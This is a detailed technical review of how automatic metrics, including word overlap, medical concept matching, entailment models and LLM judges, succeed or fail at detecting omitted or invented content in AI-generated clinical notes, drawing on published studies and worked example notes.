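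The paper nevertheless concludes that a group of scores including ROUGE-1 recall and BERTScore recall "can be relied upon" for evaluating clinical notes. This conclusion rests on an aggregate that gives half the weight to factual F1 and a quarter each to omissions and inventions. On MTS-Dialog, BERTScore recall ties for the best aggregate, 0.47, although its correlation with inventions is 0.02 and has the wrong sign. The conclusion may be reasonable for choosing between summarizers on overall content, but it does not hold for faithfulness.

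Training a score on clinical notes gave mixed results. Ben Abacha and colleagues tuned BLEURT on 17,852 pairs of note sections with quality grades from an internal review. In three of the four sets of note sections, the tuned version correlated more strongly with invented content than any other score did (−0.25 to −0.31). On the 54 whole notes, which came from the same private collection, its correlation was 0.09.

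### Six clinicians and 29 hospital summaries

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, studied the other comparison, between a summary and its source. The source was the notes that staff at a New York hospital wrote during a patient's stay. A model trained on 82,000 admissions summarized the stays of patients with HIV, who often have several illnesses at once. Six clinicians then checked 29 of the summaries, which contained 245 sentences and drew on 703 notes.

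The researchers had marked the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and actions in each summary, about 27 in all. For each one, the clinicians decided whether it was correct, had incorrect details, lacked important details or was not in the notes. They found a fault in 18% of the items: 11% had incorrect details, 3% lacked important details and 4% were not in the notes. The share of faulty items in a sentence is its human error rate, and the researchers measured how well each automatic score correlated with that rate. Adams and colleagues give the correlations as positive numbers, so higher is better.

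They expected scores trained on clinical text to do best, and tested three types of score at three levels of adaptation. BARTScore here compares each summary sentence with the source. CTC estimates which of the sentence's words are made up. The third type checks for entailment, that is, whether the source makes the sentence true.

| Version | BARTScore | CTC | Entailment | Average | Average when combined with coverage |
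|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Tuned on clinical text | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Pre-trained and tuned on clinical text | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Scores trained on more clinical text did worse, which Adams and colleagues attribute to copying. Copied sentences in these summaries were usually correct, so a score could do well by rewarding copying, and the general-purpose scores relied on this most. Coverage, which measures only copying and uses no language model, had a correlation of 0.46, slightly better than entailment and close to BERTScore's 0.48.

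The adapted scores were trained on summaries written by clinicians, who copy less than the model does. The clinicians' summaries had a coverage of 0.88 and a density of 12, compared with 0.95 and 39 for the model's. Training on the clinicians' summaries makes a score more tolerant of rewording, which doesn't help when the test consists mostly of copied text.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. When the researchers combined each score with coverage, the general-purpose versions lost their lead, because all the versions now included the same information about copying.

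They then tested the quarter of the sentences with the lowest coverage, meaning those that copied least. General-purpose BARTScore's correlation fell to 0.30 on these sentences, while the two adapted versions had correlations of 0.42 and 0.43. This reverses the order in the table, but a quarter of the test is only about 61 sentences, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.62 for one of 0.43. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and it applies only to BARTScore.

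Coverage also detects some errors much better than others. Its correlation was 0.39 with items not in the notes, 0.25 with incorrect details and 0.02 with missing details. An item that isn't in the source tends to add new words, whereas a wrong detail may be copied from the source. One summary copied the instruction "Rest - as per assessment" word for word from an earlier note, but by discharge the patient was gravely ill, and the clinicians marked the error as critical.

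Adams and colleagues also trained a new score on the model's own summaries to predict the average of existing scores that depended less on copying. It reached 0.56 alone and 0.57 combined with coverage. The best combination of an existing score with coverage reached 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

### How much of the source to compare with

The same study tested several ways of selecting which part of a long source to compare with each summary sentence. The hospital notes averaged 921 sentences per patient. The best method picked the source sentence with the most word overlap and added another only if it increased the overlap, which left 1.1 sentences on average. The average correlation with this method was 0.46 across 42 versions of the scores. Results varied most with the full source, where one version had a correlation of −0.17.

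Scoring one summary sentence at a time also helped. BARTScore had a correlation of 0.52 when the researchers scored each sentence against its own passages, but 0.44 when they scored the whole summary at once.

This advice needs adjusting for notes written from dialogue. The hospital notes and their summaries were both in clinical language, so shared words usually led to the right passage. "Dyspnea on exertion" shares no word with the patient's sentence about the stairs, so a search by word overlap couldn't match the two. A search by meaning is safer here, even though BERTScore found slightly worse passages than ROUGE in the hospital study.

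One sentence is also too little context when the answer to a question is just "no", or when the clinician later changes the plan. Adams and colleagues similarly warn that if a summary quotes an outdated laboratory value, the one sentence containing that value will seem to confirm it. For a dialogue, the selected passage should include the turns around the sentence and any later mention of the same subject.

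### When the systems copy less

A score that relies on copying can look accurate if the notes in the test differ widely in how much they copy. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call a property like this a spurious correlate, meaning that it correlates with quality in one set of texts but not in a more carefully chosen set. They compare it to using a grammar checker to judge replies in a conversation, which would work very well if every bad reply were ungrammatical.

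On news summaries from 16 systems, two trained faithfulness scores correlated more strongly with density, a measure of copying, than with human ratings of faithfulness. FactCC had a correlation of 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings. For DAE, which checks the grammatical links between words, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

Durmus and colleagues tested how well the scores rank systems. They compared systems in pairs and counted how often each score was higher for the one that people had rated as more faithful. They then repeated the count using only systems that were faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) and less dependent on copying (density below 30).

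| Score | Correct, all pairs | Correct, faithful systems that copy less |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Score trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the first three scores did worse than chance in the second group. That group is a subset of 16 systems and may contain few pairs, but such a large drop is hard to dismiss. The score in the last row came from a network that the researchers penalised whenever its internal representation could predict density. It did better in both columns, so a score doesn't have to rely on copying, though 59% is still poor.

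Large language models make this more pressing for clinical notes. Adams and colleagues point to evidence that these models copy less than older systems when summarizing news, and expect that scores for clinical summaries will therefore need adapting. Two modern AI scribes may both reword freely and seldom invent anything, like the systems in the second group. If one is told to use more medical terms, it will score lower on a measure that depends on copying, even if its content hasn't changed.

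Adams and colleagues recommend reporting each score's correlation with copying alongside its correlation with human judgement. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, a 2024 paper on scores that need no reference, reports these correlations for its own scores. For clinical notes, an evaluator who already has clinicians' labels can do this by calculating coverage for every sentence, then check whether the score still works on the quarter of sentences with the lowest coverage.

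### From news articles to conversations

Many of these scores were trained on news, but conversations contain slang, unfinished sentences and facts spread over several turns. Huang, Celikyilmaz and Li (2022), in *ED-FAITH*, tested the scores on summaries of everyday chats, using human ratings of faithfulness from 1 to 10. CTC's correlation with the human ratings was about 0.12, compared with 0.43 on one set of news summaries. BARTScore trained on news reached 0.18 on the chats. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which compare the summary with a human-written one, reached 0.25 and 0.30, but these correlations are still too low for judging a single summary.

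BARTScore's correlation rose to 0.27 after training on Reddit discussions and to 0.33 after training on chats from the test's own collection. It reached 0.34 when the researchers also trained it to assign a low probability to deliberately corrupted summaries, such as ones with people's names swapped. A larger language model without special training had the highest correlation, 0.38. CTC got worse with training, perhaps because its method of creating false examples doesn't suit dialogue.

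Huang and colleagues tested only casual chats between friends. Medical visits are longer and more formal, and summarizing them also requires translating lay terms into clinical ones, so the figures may well be worse there.

### What the scores are still good for

Word overlap and similarity scores take little computation, run quickly and are repeatable, so they are useful for comparing versions of one summarizer on the same dialogues and reference notes. A developer can see within minutes if ROUGE recall has dropped sharply after an update, which may mean that the new version is leaving out a section. If the style of the notes has also changed, the drop may only reflect different vocabulary.

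Overlap and similarity scores can also reveal large differences between models. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, used three language models to generate notes for 326 dialogues, then compared them with reference notes using the average of seven scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore. Switching on GPT-5.4's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, lowered its average from 0.515 to 0.454. Two LLM judges also rated those notes lower, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. A version of GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked best overall with both judges and on the averaged scores.

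That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the judges saw the reference note as well as the dialogue, and Faisal acknowledges that they may have rewarded phrasing similar to the reference. Small differences in score are even weaker evidence. For example, giving GPT-5.4 an example note from the same dataset raised its average from 0.515 to 0.527, which could reflect better content or just closer imitation of the dataset's style.

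A radiology study found similar results. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, a 2026 study of reports on cone-beam CT scans, compared ROUGE-L and a related score, BLEU, with clinicians' opinions. In absolute value, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.56 with clinicians' preferences between reports and 0.43 to 0.45 with their judgments of factual consistency. The study recommends using the scores as quick proxies for preference and completeness, and expert review for safety and correctness.

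For clinical notes, these scores are most defensible as a screen for omissions. An evaluator can rank drafts by BERTScore recall against audited reference notes and have clinicians read the lowest-scoring ones first. A low score may only reflect unusual wording, in which case the clinician loses a few minutes. High-scoring drafts still need to be checked for inventions, since Note E would have one of the highest scores.

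## Scoring by matching medical terms

Word overlap penalises Note B partly because "emesis" and "vomiting" are different strings, although the UMLS catalogue lists them under one concept. Several scores for clinical notes therefore compare concepts instead of words. These scores penalise synonyms less than ROUGE does, but they reduce a note to a set of medical terms. The details that make Notes C, D and E false ("20 mg" and a missing "No") are not medical terms.

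### How term scores work

A term score takes three steps:

1. Find the medical terms in each text, such as "short of breath" or "lisinopril".
2. Link each term to a concept in UMLS or another vocabulary and record its identifier.
3. Compare the two sets of identifiers. A concept counts once, however often the text repeats it.

A program called a linker does the first two steps. QuickUMLS, for example, searches the text for strings that match names in the catalogue.

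Joshi and colleagues used such a score alongside their doctors' ratings. They add up the counts over all the notes in the test before dividing:

concept precision = concepts in both the draft and the reference / concepts in the draft

concept recall = concepts in both the draft and the reference / concepts in the reference

Concept F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These formulas compare the draft with the reference note, but the same paper describes a false positive as a concept missing from the original conversation. If the patient says "Zestril" and the draft and reference note both have "lisinopril", the drug is correct under the formulas but may be a false positive under that description. Anyone reading a published Concept F1 should check whether the draft was compared with the reference note or the conversation.

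*ACI-BENCH* introduced a similar score, MEDCON, which is the F1 between the UMLS concepts that QuickUMLS finds in the draft and in the reference. It counts only concepts in the UMLS groups for anatomy, chemicals and drugs, devices, disorders, genes, phenomena and physiology. Procedures are left out, so a draft that included an endoscopy nobody mentioned would not score lower for it. According to a footnote, MEDCON also ignores whether the note affirms or denies a condition.

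The ACI-Bench results show that a text can get a high term score without summarising anything. The whole transcript, submitted as the note, had a MEDCON of 55.65, close to the 57.78 for GPT-4's notes. (The paper's text gives the transcript's score as 33.30, but its table lists that figure for another baseline.) A BART model trained on the dataset had the highest ROUGE-1, 53.46, but its MEDCON was 48.23, well below the transcript's. ROUGE-1 penalises extra words, so GPT-4's notes scored much higher on it (51.76) than the transcript did (32.84).

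### Comparing three texts at once

Concept F1 and MEDCON don't distinguish between a term the system invented and one that the reference note left out. Shing and colleagues addressed this by also using the source. Their Venn diagram groups terms by whether they appear in the source, the reference and the system's draft, and a term's group determines how it counts.

| Where the term occurs | Effect |
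|---|---|
| Source, reference and draft | Raises precision and recall |
| Source and draft only | Lowers precision |
| Reference and draft only | Lowers precision |
| Draft only | Lowers precision and counts as an incorrect hallucination |
| Source and reference only | Lowers recall |
| Reference only | None |

The measures are:

faithfulness-adjusted precision = terms in all three texts / terms in the draft

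faithfulness-adjusted recall = terms in all three texts / terms in both the source and the reference

incorrect hallucination rate = terms in the draft only / terms in the draft

The recall formula has an advantage over Concept F1 because it doesn't penalize a draft for omitting things that only the clinician knew. One reference summary in the data listed stable angina, which the earlier hospital notes never mentioned, and a system that left it out scored no lower.

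Shing and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F3 score, which treats recall as three times as important, since a clinician can delete irrelevant content more easily than notice missing content:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

This weighting can hide a lot of irrelevant text. In the section on the patient's hospital course, a system that rewrote one sentence at a time had a precision of 20.4% and a recall of 52.9%, for an F3 of 45.6. The better of two BART systems had a higher precision, 37.4%, but a recall of 26.8%, for an F3 of 27.6. Precision can also mislead, as when a simple program that searched the earlier notes for the right section had a precision of 97.4% for the chief complaint because most of what it found was the section's title.

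An unmatched synonym can count in two ways. Suppose a program compares exact strings and the reference is Note B. If the draft is also Note B, none of its four terms occurs in the dialogue, so its faithfulness-adjusted precision is 0. Its incorrect hallucination rate is also 0, because the reference contains the same terms. (Recall is 0/0, which has no value.)

Suppose the draft is the other clinician's faithful note, "SOB on exertion. ACE inhibitor for high BP. Denies vomiting." Only "vomiting" occurs in the dialogue. The other three terms are in neither the dialogue nor the reference note, so the incorrect hallucination rate is 75%. Notes C and D are false but have a rate of 0, because all their terms come from the patient. A low rate may therefore mean only that the software copies the patient's words or uses the same terms as the reference writer.

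### Matching the example to the dialogue

The dialogue has four terms: "short of breath", "Zestril", "blood pressure" and "vomiting". Note B has "dyspnea on exertion", "lisinopril", "hypertension" and "emesis". Exact string matching finds 0 of the dialogue's 4 terms in Note B.

Concept identifiers alone recover "emesis". To recover "lisinopril", a scorer also has to follow the relation that RxNorm, the drug vocabulary in UMLS, records between the separate entries for a brand name and its ingredient. "Dyspnea on exertion" has its own entry below "dyspnea" in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, so it matches only if the scorer accepts a broader or narrower concept. With both additions, the scorer recovers three of the four terms. "Hypertension" is a disease and "blood pressure" is a measurement, so no synonym or brand-name relation joins them, and matching them requires clinical inference.

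The table shows how many of each note's four terms match as these rules are added to the scorer. In the last column, a term must also have the same negation and dose as in the dialogue.

| Note | Exact string | Identifiers | Plus ingredients | Plus hierarchy | Plus negation and dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copied | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B: reworded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C: Note A with an invented dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
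| D: Note A without "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E: Note B without "No" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Better synonym matching raises Note E's score exactly as much as Note B's. Even with the full set of rules, Note B scores the same as two false notes, unless the scorer excludes "hypertension" as an inference, which gives Note B 3 of 3. If the scorer compares the drafts with the reference instead, Note E gets a Concept F1 of 1.00, while Note A gets 0.25 with identifiers alone and at most 0.75 with the looser rules.

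Scorers should check such mappings in the UMLS release they use, because the links change between releases. Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) ran the same linker on medical exam questions with different releases in *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*. The average number of concepts per question rose from 57.7 with the first release of 2020 to 71.8 with the first release of 2021. Of the 25 studies they reviewed, 84% did not name the release.

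### Seven failures and their repairs

The first four fixes below loosen the comparison so that faithful rewordings can pass, and the last three tighten it so that false statements fail. All of them still accept some errors.

| Failure | In the dialogue | In the note | Repair | What the repair still accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay phrase | "It burns when I pee" | "Dysuria" | Match by similarity of meaning | A similar term for another body part |
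| Brand name | "Zestril" | "Lisinopril" | Compare ingredients | "Lisinopril" for "Zestoretic", if one shared ingredient is enough |
| Level of detail | "Short of breath" | "Dyspnea on exertion" | Accept broader and narrower concepts | "Type 2 diabetes" for "diabetes" |
| Abbreviation | "High blood pressure" | "HTN" | Accept every listed expansion | "Mitral stenosis" when the doctor said "MS" and meant multiple sclerosis |
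| Negation | "No vomiting" | "Emesis" | Label terms as present or absent | "Denies vomiting" for a patient who stopped vomiting yesterday |
| Dose | "Zestril" | "Zestril 20 mg" | Compare the numbers too | A dose that belongs to another drug |
| Who has it | "My mother has diabetes" | "Diabetes" | Label terms as patient or family | "Father has diabetes" |

Matching terms by similarity of meaning can accept the wrong term. The scorer compares numerical representations of the terms, as BERTScore does, and accepts pairs that are similar enough. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* gives examples from BioBERT, a model trained on biomedical text. The closest match for "hand weakness" was "shoulder weakness", with a similarity of 0.97, while the correct "hand muscle weakness" had 0.96. "Absent ankle jerks" was closer to an absent knee reflex than to absent ankle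 reflexes. In both examples, any cut-off that accepts the right term also accepts the wrong one. GPT-3.5 chose the right terms when it had a list of candidates, which suggests using similarity only to find candidates.

Differences in level of detail are hard to score because the linker may have discarded the detail that matters. A scorer could reject all narrower terms, so that "type 2 diabetes" fails for a patient who mentioned only "diabetes". The same rule would reject "dyspnea on exertion", because the linker reduces the patient's sentence to "short of breath" and drops the mention of stairs. Checking the reference note may not help either, since *ACI-BENCH* lists "type II" after "diabetes" among the unsupported details that its annotators left in place.

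Accepting broader terms can also cause errors when the patient denies a symptom. A scorer that accepts both broader and narrower concepts would pass "denies gastrointestinal bleeding" for a patient who denied only black stools. Negation labels wouldn't catch the error, because both terms are marked absent.

#### Negation in conversation

Joshi and colleagues measure negation separately. They use NegEx, a program that looks for words such as "no" and "denies" near a medical term, and calculate a Negation F1 for the terms in the draft. Searching near the term makes sense for a note, where "no" and "vomiting" are usually in the same sentence, but not for a dialogue, where "no" often comes in the next turn.

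In *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023) had GPT-3 read each clinician's turn together with the patient's reply and label every symptom or disease as present, absent or unknown. A later step checked whether the conversation showed the unknown ones to be present or absent. In one configuration, adding that step raised the score for the summary's section on unknown symptoms from 46.4 to 55.8. The "unknown" label also prevents the software from recording an unanswered question as a denial.

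#### Doses and other numbers

A random example from Shing and colleagues shows why matching terms alone is not enough. The earlier hospital notes listed a baseline creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.3 for a patient with chronic kidney disease, but one system changed it to 1.5. Term matching would miss this clinical error because the disease and the test have the same names in both texts.

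Comparing the numbers as a second set would catch this error but not the "15 pack-year history" in the Augnito note, because "fifteen" is in the dialogue. The comparison has to keep each number with its drug, test or duration. It also has to make some allowance for units, which people often leave out when they speak. *ACI-BENCH* gives "mg/dl" after a test result and "by oral route" after a tablet as examples of text without support in the transcript, and a strict comparison would flag both.

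### How well linkers handle patients' language

All these repairs depend on the linker finding the right concept. This is harder in the dialogue than in the summary, because patients rarely use catalogue names and most linkers were developed on clinical or scientific text.

In *UMCR*, Lamarche and Zouag (2026) tested linkers on 11 collections of medical text. A linker got credit for a term only if the phrase it marked overlapped the human annotators' phrase and it chose exactly the same concept. The table gives the F1 scores of QuickUMLS and of their method, in which the language model Qwen3.8-27B searches the catalogue before choosing a concept.

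| Text | QuickUMLS | Language model with search |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge notes | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Intensive-care discharge notes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Patient forum posts | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Reddit and Twitter posts | 0.11 | 0.34 |

QuickUMLS scores much lower on the patient forum than on the first set of discharge notes. Patients' wording can't be the only cause, because it scores even lower, 0.15, on the second set of discharge notes. Lamarche and Zouag attribute their own method's lowest scores to thin or unusually specific annotation rules and, for the social media posts, to an unusual task. A system trained on the forum collection reached 0.65 on it, perhaps because it had learned the collection's annotation rules as well as the patients' vocabulary. None of the collections contains transcripts of medical visits.

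*AskGLP1* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It studies patients' online accounts of GLP-1 drugs, which include several treatments for diabetes and obesity, and links phrases such as "sulfur burps" to MedDRA, a vocabulary of side effects whose lowest level includes lay expressions. A search by meaning retrieves the ten closest terms, and GPT-6 Luna reads the phrase in context and chooses one or none. Human annotators agreed with its choice for 96 of 100 side effects and 89 of 100 reasons for taking a drug. But they saw the same ten candidates, so the test doesn't measure how often the search missed the right term.

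Without the search step, a language model may give invalid codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to write SNOMED CT codes for terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of the codes were not in the current US release. Some of these were out of date or came from another country's edition.

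A scorer can remove invented codes by checking them against the official list, but this does not catch real codes that are wrong. When Born and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the exact phrases to code, 14% of its codes did not exist, 45% were correct and 41% were real but did not match the annotations. When the model chose from five retrieved candidates, it invented almost no codes, but it agreed with the annotations less often than when it found the phrases and wrote the codes from memory. The researchers acknowledge that the test set favours their own product, because they used their company's linker to add many of the annotations. The count of invented codes is more reliable, since it depends only on the official list.

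Many apparent errors also occur because a linker chooses a valid concept that is slightly too broad. Amazon's linker often did this, for example by choosing "adverse reaction" for "adverse reaction to drug". Its F1 was 0.25% when Born and colleagues counted only its first choice and 22.4% when they counted its first five.

For scoring a note, consistency can matter as much as correctness. If a linker assigns the same wrong concept to "emesis" and "vomiting", the two still match. A linker that adds irrelevant concepts to both texts is more worrying, because it produces meaningless matches. Zeng and colleagues hand-labelled the concepts that two popular linkers, MetaMap and scispaCy, found in 40 short exam answers. Only 35.6% of MetaMap's links and 46.7% of scispaCy's were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be clinically useful. MetaMap did find at least one correct concept in every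 answer, so the problem was mainly the extra concepts.

### Term scores beside doctors' judgements

Ben Abacha and colleagues tested term matching on clinical notes with a score called MIST. It represents each UMLS concept by numbers learned from its relations to other concepts, then measures how similar the draft's concepts are to those in the reference. Across their datasets, MIST had an average correlation of 0.55 with the share of reference facts that the draft got right, but only −0.02 with invented content. This is partly because the formula adds up the similarities of the draft's concepts and divides by the number of concepts in the reference, so an invented drug that resembles a real one raises the score.

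Giving medical words extra weight in an existing score made little difference on average. When the researchers doubled the weight of these words in BARTScore, its correlation with invented content went from −0.37 to −0.38.

*FAMESUMM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to train summarizers on examples of faithful and unfaithful text. It also compared Concept F1 and Shing and colleagues' recall measure with doctors' votes. In one test set, the models had to shorten patients' written health questions. Three doctors judged 100 summaries from each model.

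| Model | Concept F1 | Faithfulness-adjusted recall | Faithful according to at least two doctors | Faithful according to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, a general summarizer | 26.2 | 0.319 | 71 | 54 |
| PEGASUS with CLIFF, an earlier training method | 30.2 | 0.322 | 70 | 59 |
| PEGASUS with FaMeSumm, trusting every reference | 28.9 | 0.327 | 73 | 60 |
| PEGASUS with FaMeSumm | 30.9 | 0.349 | 76 | 66 |

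The recall measure ranks the four models in the same order as the unanimous votes. Concept F1 ranks CLIFF too high, and by the majority vote CLIFF was no improvement. Four models are too few to establish that either score ranks systems reliably.

For individual summaries, the results were clearly worse. The recall measure had a correlation of only 0.171 with the doctors' judgements of the full FaMeSumm model, which could be due to chance if it rests on all 100 summaries. A score based on entailment reached 0.312. A term score might therefore help to compare models but be of little use for deciding whether a particular note is safe to sign.

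FaMeSumm's training also shows how a term check can discourage rewording. It treats a reference summary as a faithful example only if all its medical concepts occur in the source, and otherwise trains the model to avoid it. Note B would fail because of "hypertension", so the model would learn to avoid the clinician's own note. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a term missing from the source does not prove a summary unfaithful. The check did improve the doctors' votes on health questions (last two rows), but a summarizer for clinical notes has to learn to reword much more.

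#### Letting a language model match the terms

Nair and colleagues replaced the linker and the catalogue with GPT-3. One prompt extracts the medical concepts from a section of the summary. A second, the verifier, decides whether each concept is present in the other text, even in different words. It can match "back pain" to "some pain in the backside", for example. The scores are:

GPT-Precision = draft concepts that the verifier finds in the reference / all draft concepts

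GPT-Recall = reference concepts that the verifier finds in the draft / all reference concepts

The summaries have separate sections for symptoms that are present, absent and unknown, and the scores compare each section only with its counterpart. A symptom in the wrong section therefore counts as an error, which provides a simple check for negation. The method still doesn't check doses unless the extractor includes them in the concept.

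The researchers used the resulting F1 to compare their method, which extracts the medical terms before writing the summary, with a single prompt. On 100 telehealth chats, the two methods averaged 58.7 and 58.5. But when doctors compared them on 50 of the chats, they preferred the new method by 66% to 34%. The doctors also found that 28% of its summaries contained incorrect information that could harm the patient, often because a symptom or condition had the wrong status. The F1 score does not measure how serious those errors were. It may also favour GPT-3's phrasing or choice of content, since physicians produced the reference summaries by editing an earlier GPT-3 model's drafts.

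The unmatched terms are often more useful than the score. A reviewer should immediately check any drug in the note that matches nothing in the dialogue by name or ingredient, because drugs have few lay synonyms and a wrong one can do harm. An unmatched symptom is more likely to be a rewording. A reviewer can go through both lists quickly, but must also read the matched terms in context, since every term in Note D has a match.

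## Checking each statement against the dialogue

To catch the error in Note D, a scorer has to read whole statements, such as "The patient has been vomiting", which the patient's "No vomiting" contradicts. Scorers who work at this level split the note into statements, find the turns of the dialogue that bear on each one, decide whether those turns support it, and record the evidence. The score is

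supported statements / all statements in the note

A mistake at any of these steps ends up in the score, where it looks like a mistake by the summarizer.

### Splitting the note

Splitting a summary at full stops takes little computation, but clinicians often don't write in full sentences. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's other notes. They tested it on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, and three clinicians labelled each statement. When the researchers split physicians' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the results could not be checked. Most of these were fragments or vague phrases, and some were orders or questions. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as short claims, the figure fell to 0.4%.

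The scorer also has to decide how small the statements should be. A prompt in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) gives an example that splits "There is a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe" into five facts: there is a consolidation (a patch of lung where fluid has replaced the air), it is dense, it is on the left, it is in a lobe, and it is in the lower part of the left lobe. If the consolidation is really on the right, three of the five facts are still true, so the sentence scores 60%, although a doctor would call it wrong. As a single statement, it would score zero. Percentages from two studies are therefore comparable only if both split their notes the same way.

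Language models differ widely in how many facts they split a note into. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four models split 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems. On discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Medical experts who reviewed the facts from 20 notes found that only one list in 20 was complete. Nobody checks a statement that the splitter has dropped, so if that statement is an invented dose, the note's faithfulness score goes up.

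A statement can also lose its context. The experts judged that 12% of GPT-4o's facts could not be understood on their own. The reviewing guidelines give the example "It is left sided", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" is. In other cases the splitter adds a connection that the summarizer didn't write. One summary in the hospital study listed several tests, ending with an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The splitter turned this into the absurd claim that the heart ultrasound showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye.

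Hossain and colleagues guard against such errors by discarding any statement that its own note does not support. Their splitter passed this check 99.8% to 99.9% of the time. The check cannot detect dropped statements, and it could accept a statement with no clear subject, such as "It is left sided", so the splitting instruction has to prevent both faults. Each statement should keep its subject, negation, timing and any expression of doubt. For example, "Zestril 20 mg" should become "The patient takes Zestril" and "The patient's dose of Zestril is 20 mg", rather than just "The dose is 20 mg".

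### Finding the relevant turns

A search by word overlap can miss turns that a note has reworded, such as the patient's sentence about the stairs, which becomes "dyspnea on exertion". The judge then receives irrelevant turns and correctly labels the statement as unsupported by them. A scorer can therefore penalise rewording even when its judge handles every synonym correctly.

Chung and colleagues did best when they combined a search by meaning with a search by words and had another model re-rank the combined results. The number of retrieved facts mattered most. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 facts per statement, the most their computers could handle.

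They needed a search because hospital records are long. A clinic visit of about 1,500 words is short enough for the judge to read in full, so a search can't miss relevant turns, though the judge can still overlook a passage. When Hossain and colleagues gave a judge full transcripts of therapy sessions, it found no support for a quarter of 4,703 statements that their software had added to draft notes. They could not tell how many of these were invented and how many had support that the judge missed. Numbering the turns and asking the judge to cite them makes such misses easier to spot.

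The judge also needs the doctor's questions. In the sample transcript in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the patient's "No, nothing like that" supports "denies melena" only when read with the doctor's question about black stools.

### Deciding whether the dialogue supports a statement

An entailment model is a language model trained on pairs of texts. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or does neither. For a clinical note, the premise is the dialogue and the hypothesis is a statement from the note. Some versions output a number between 0 and 1 instead, so the scorer has to choose a cut-off. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) combines an entailment score with a measure of the summarizer's attention to the source while writing each sentence. High attention shows that the summarizer was using the source, but the sentence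 may still misrepresent it.

Question-answering scores check a summary less directly, by turning its sentences into questions. FEQA, the news study that linked new wording to factual errors, introduced one such score. A program hides a name or phrase in a summary sentence and turns the rest into a question. A second model answers the question from the source, and the program compares its answer with the hidden phrase. From Note B, the question might be "What does the patient take for hypertension?" The note's answer is "lisinopril" and the dialogue's is "Zestril". If the program compares answers by their words, as FEQA does, the note gets no credit, so the score again penalizes synonyms. It can also miss a negation if the question asks which symptom the patient has and the answering model picks "vomiting" out of "No vomiting".

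An LLM judge receives the same premise and hypothesis, along with written instructions. The simplest judge returns 1 if the premise fully entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The instructions can explain what counts as a rewording, which is the main advantage over an entailment model.

#### DocLens

*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of scorer on ACI-Bench. Its four measures are all based on entailment but compare different texts.

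| Measure | Premise | What the scorer checks | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | The draft | Each statement in the reference note | The draft is complete |
| Claim precision | The reference note | Each statement in the draft | The draft contains little that the reference lacks |
| Citation recall | The dialogue turns that the draft cites | Each sentence in the draft | The cited turns support the draft |
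| Citation precision | The same turns | Each citation | The draft cites few irrelevant turns |

Only citation recall tests the draft against the dialogue, and it also marks a true sentence as unsupported if it cites the wrong turn. Citation precision counts a citation as useful if all the cited turns together support the sentence, and either the turn in question supports it alone or the other turns don't support it without that turn. For example, if the sentence "The patient has not vomited" cites the doctor's "Any vomiting?" and the patient's "No", both citations are useful because neither turn is enough alone.

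Xie and colleagues compared claim recall with the judgement of medical experts. For each comparison, they chose pairs of drafts that GPT-4's claim recall and another score had ranked differently. Three experts then judged how complete each draft was. The table gives the other score's correlation with the experts first, then that of GPT-4's claim recall.

| Score compared with GPT-4 | Physical examination | Assessment and plan |
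|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.33 and 0.79 | −0.39 and 0.73 |
| MEDCON recall | 0.14 and 0.75 | 0.13 and 0.82 |
| TRUE, an entailment model | 0.71 and 0.95 | 0.25 and 0.52 |
| Mistral, a smaller LLM judge | 0.63 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.70 |

GPT-4 did better every time. Its figure varies between rows because each row uses different drafts. These are strong results for measuring completeness against a reference note, but they do not show that GPT-4 can recognise an invented statement by reading a dialogue. Kalavantavanich and colleagues still use the DocLens prompt, now with GPT-5.4-mini, and they too measure completeness, by checking how many facts from the transcript appear in the note.

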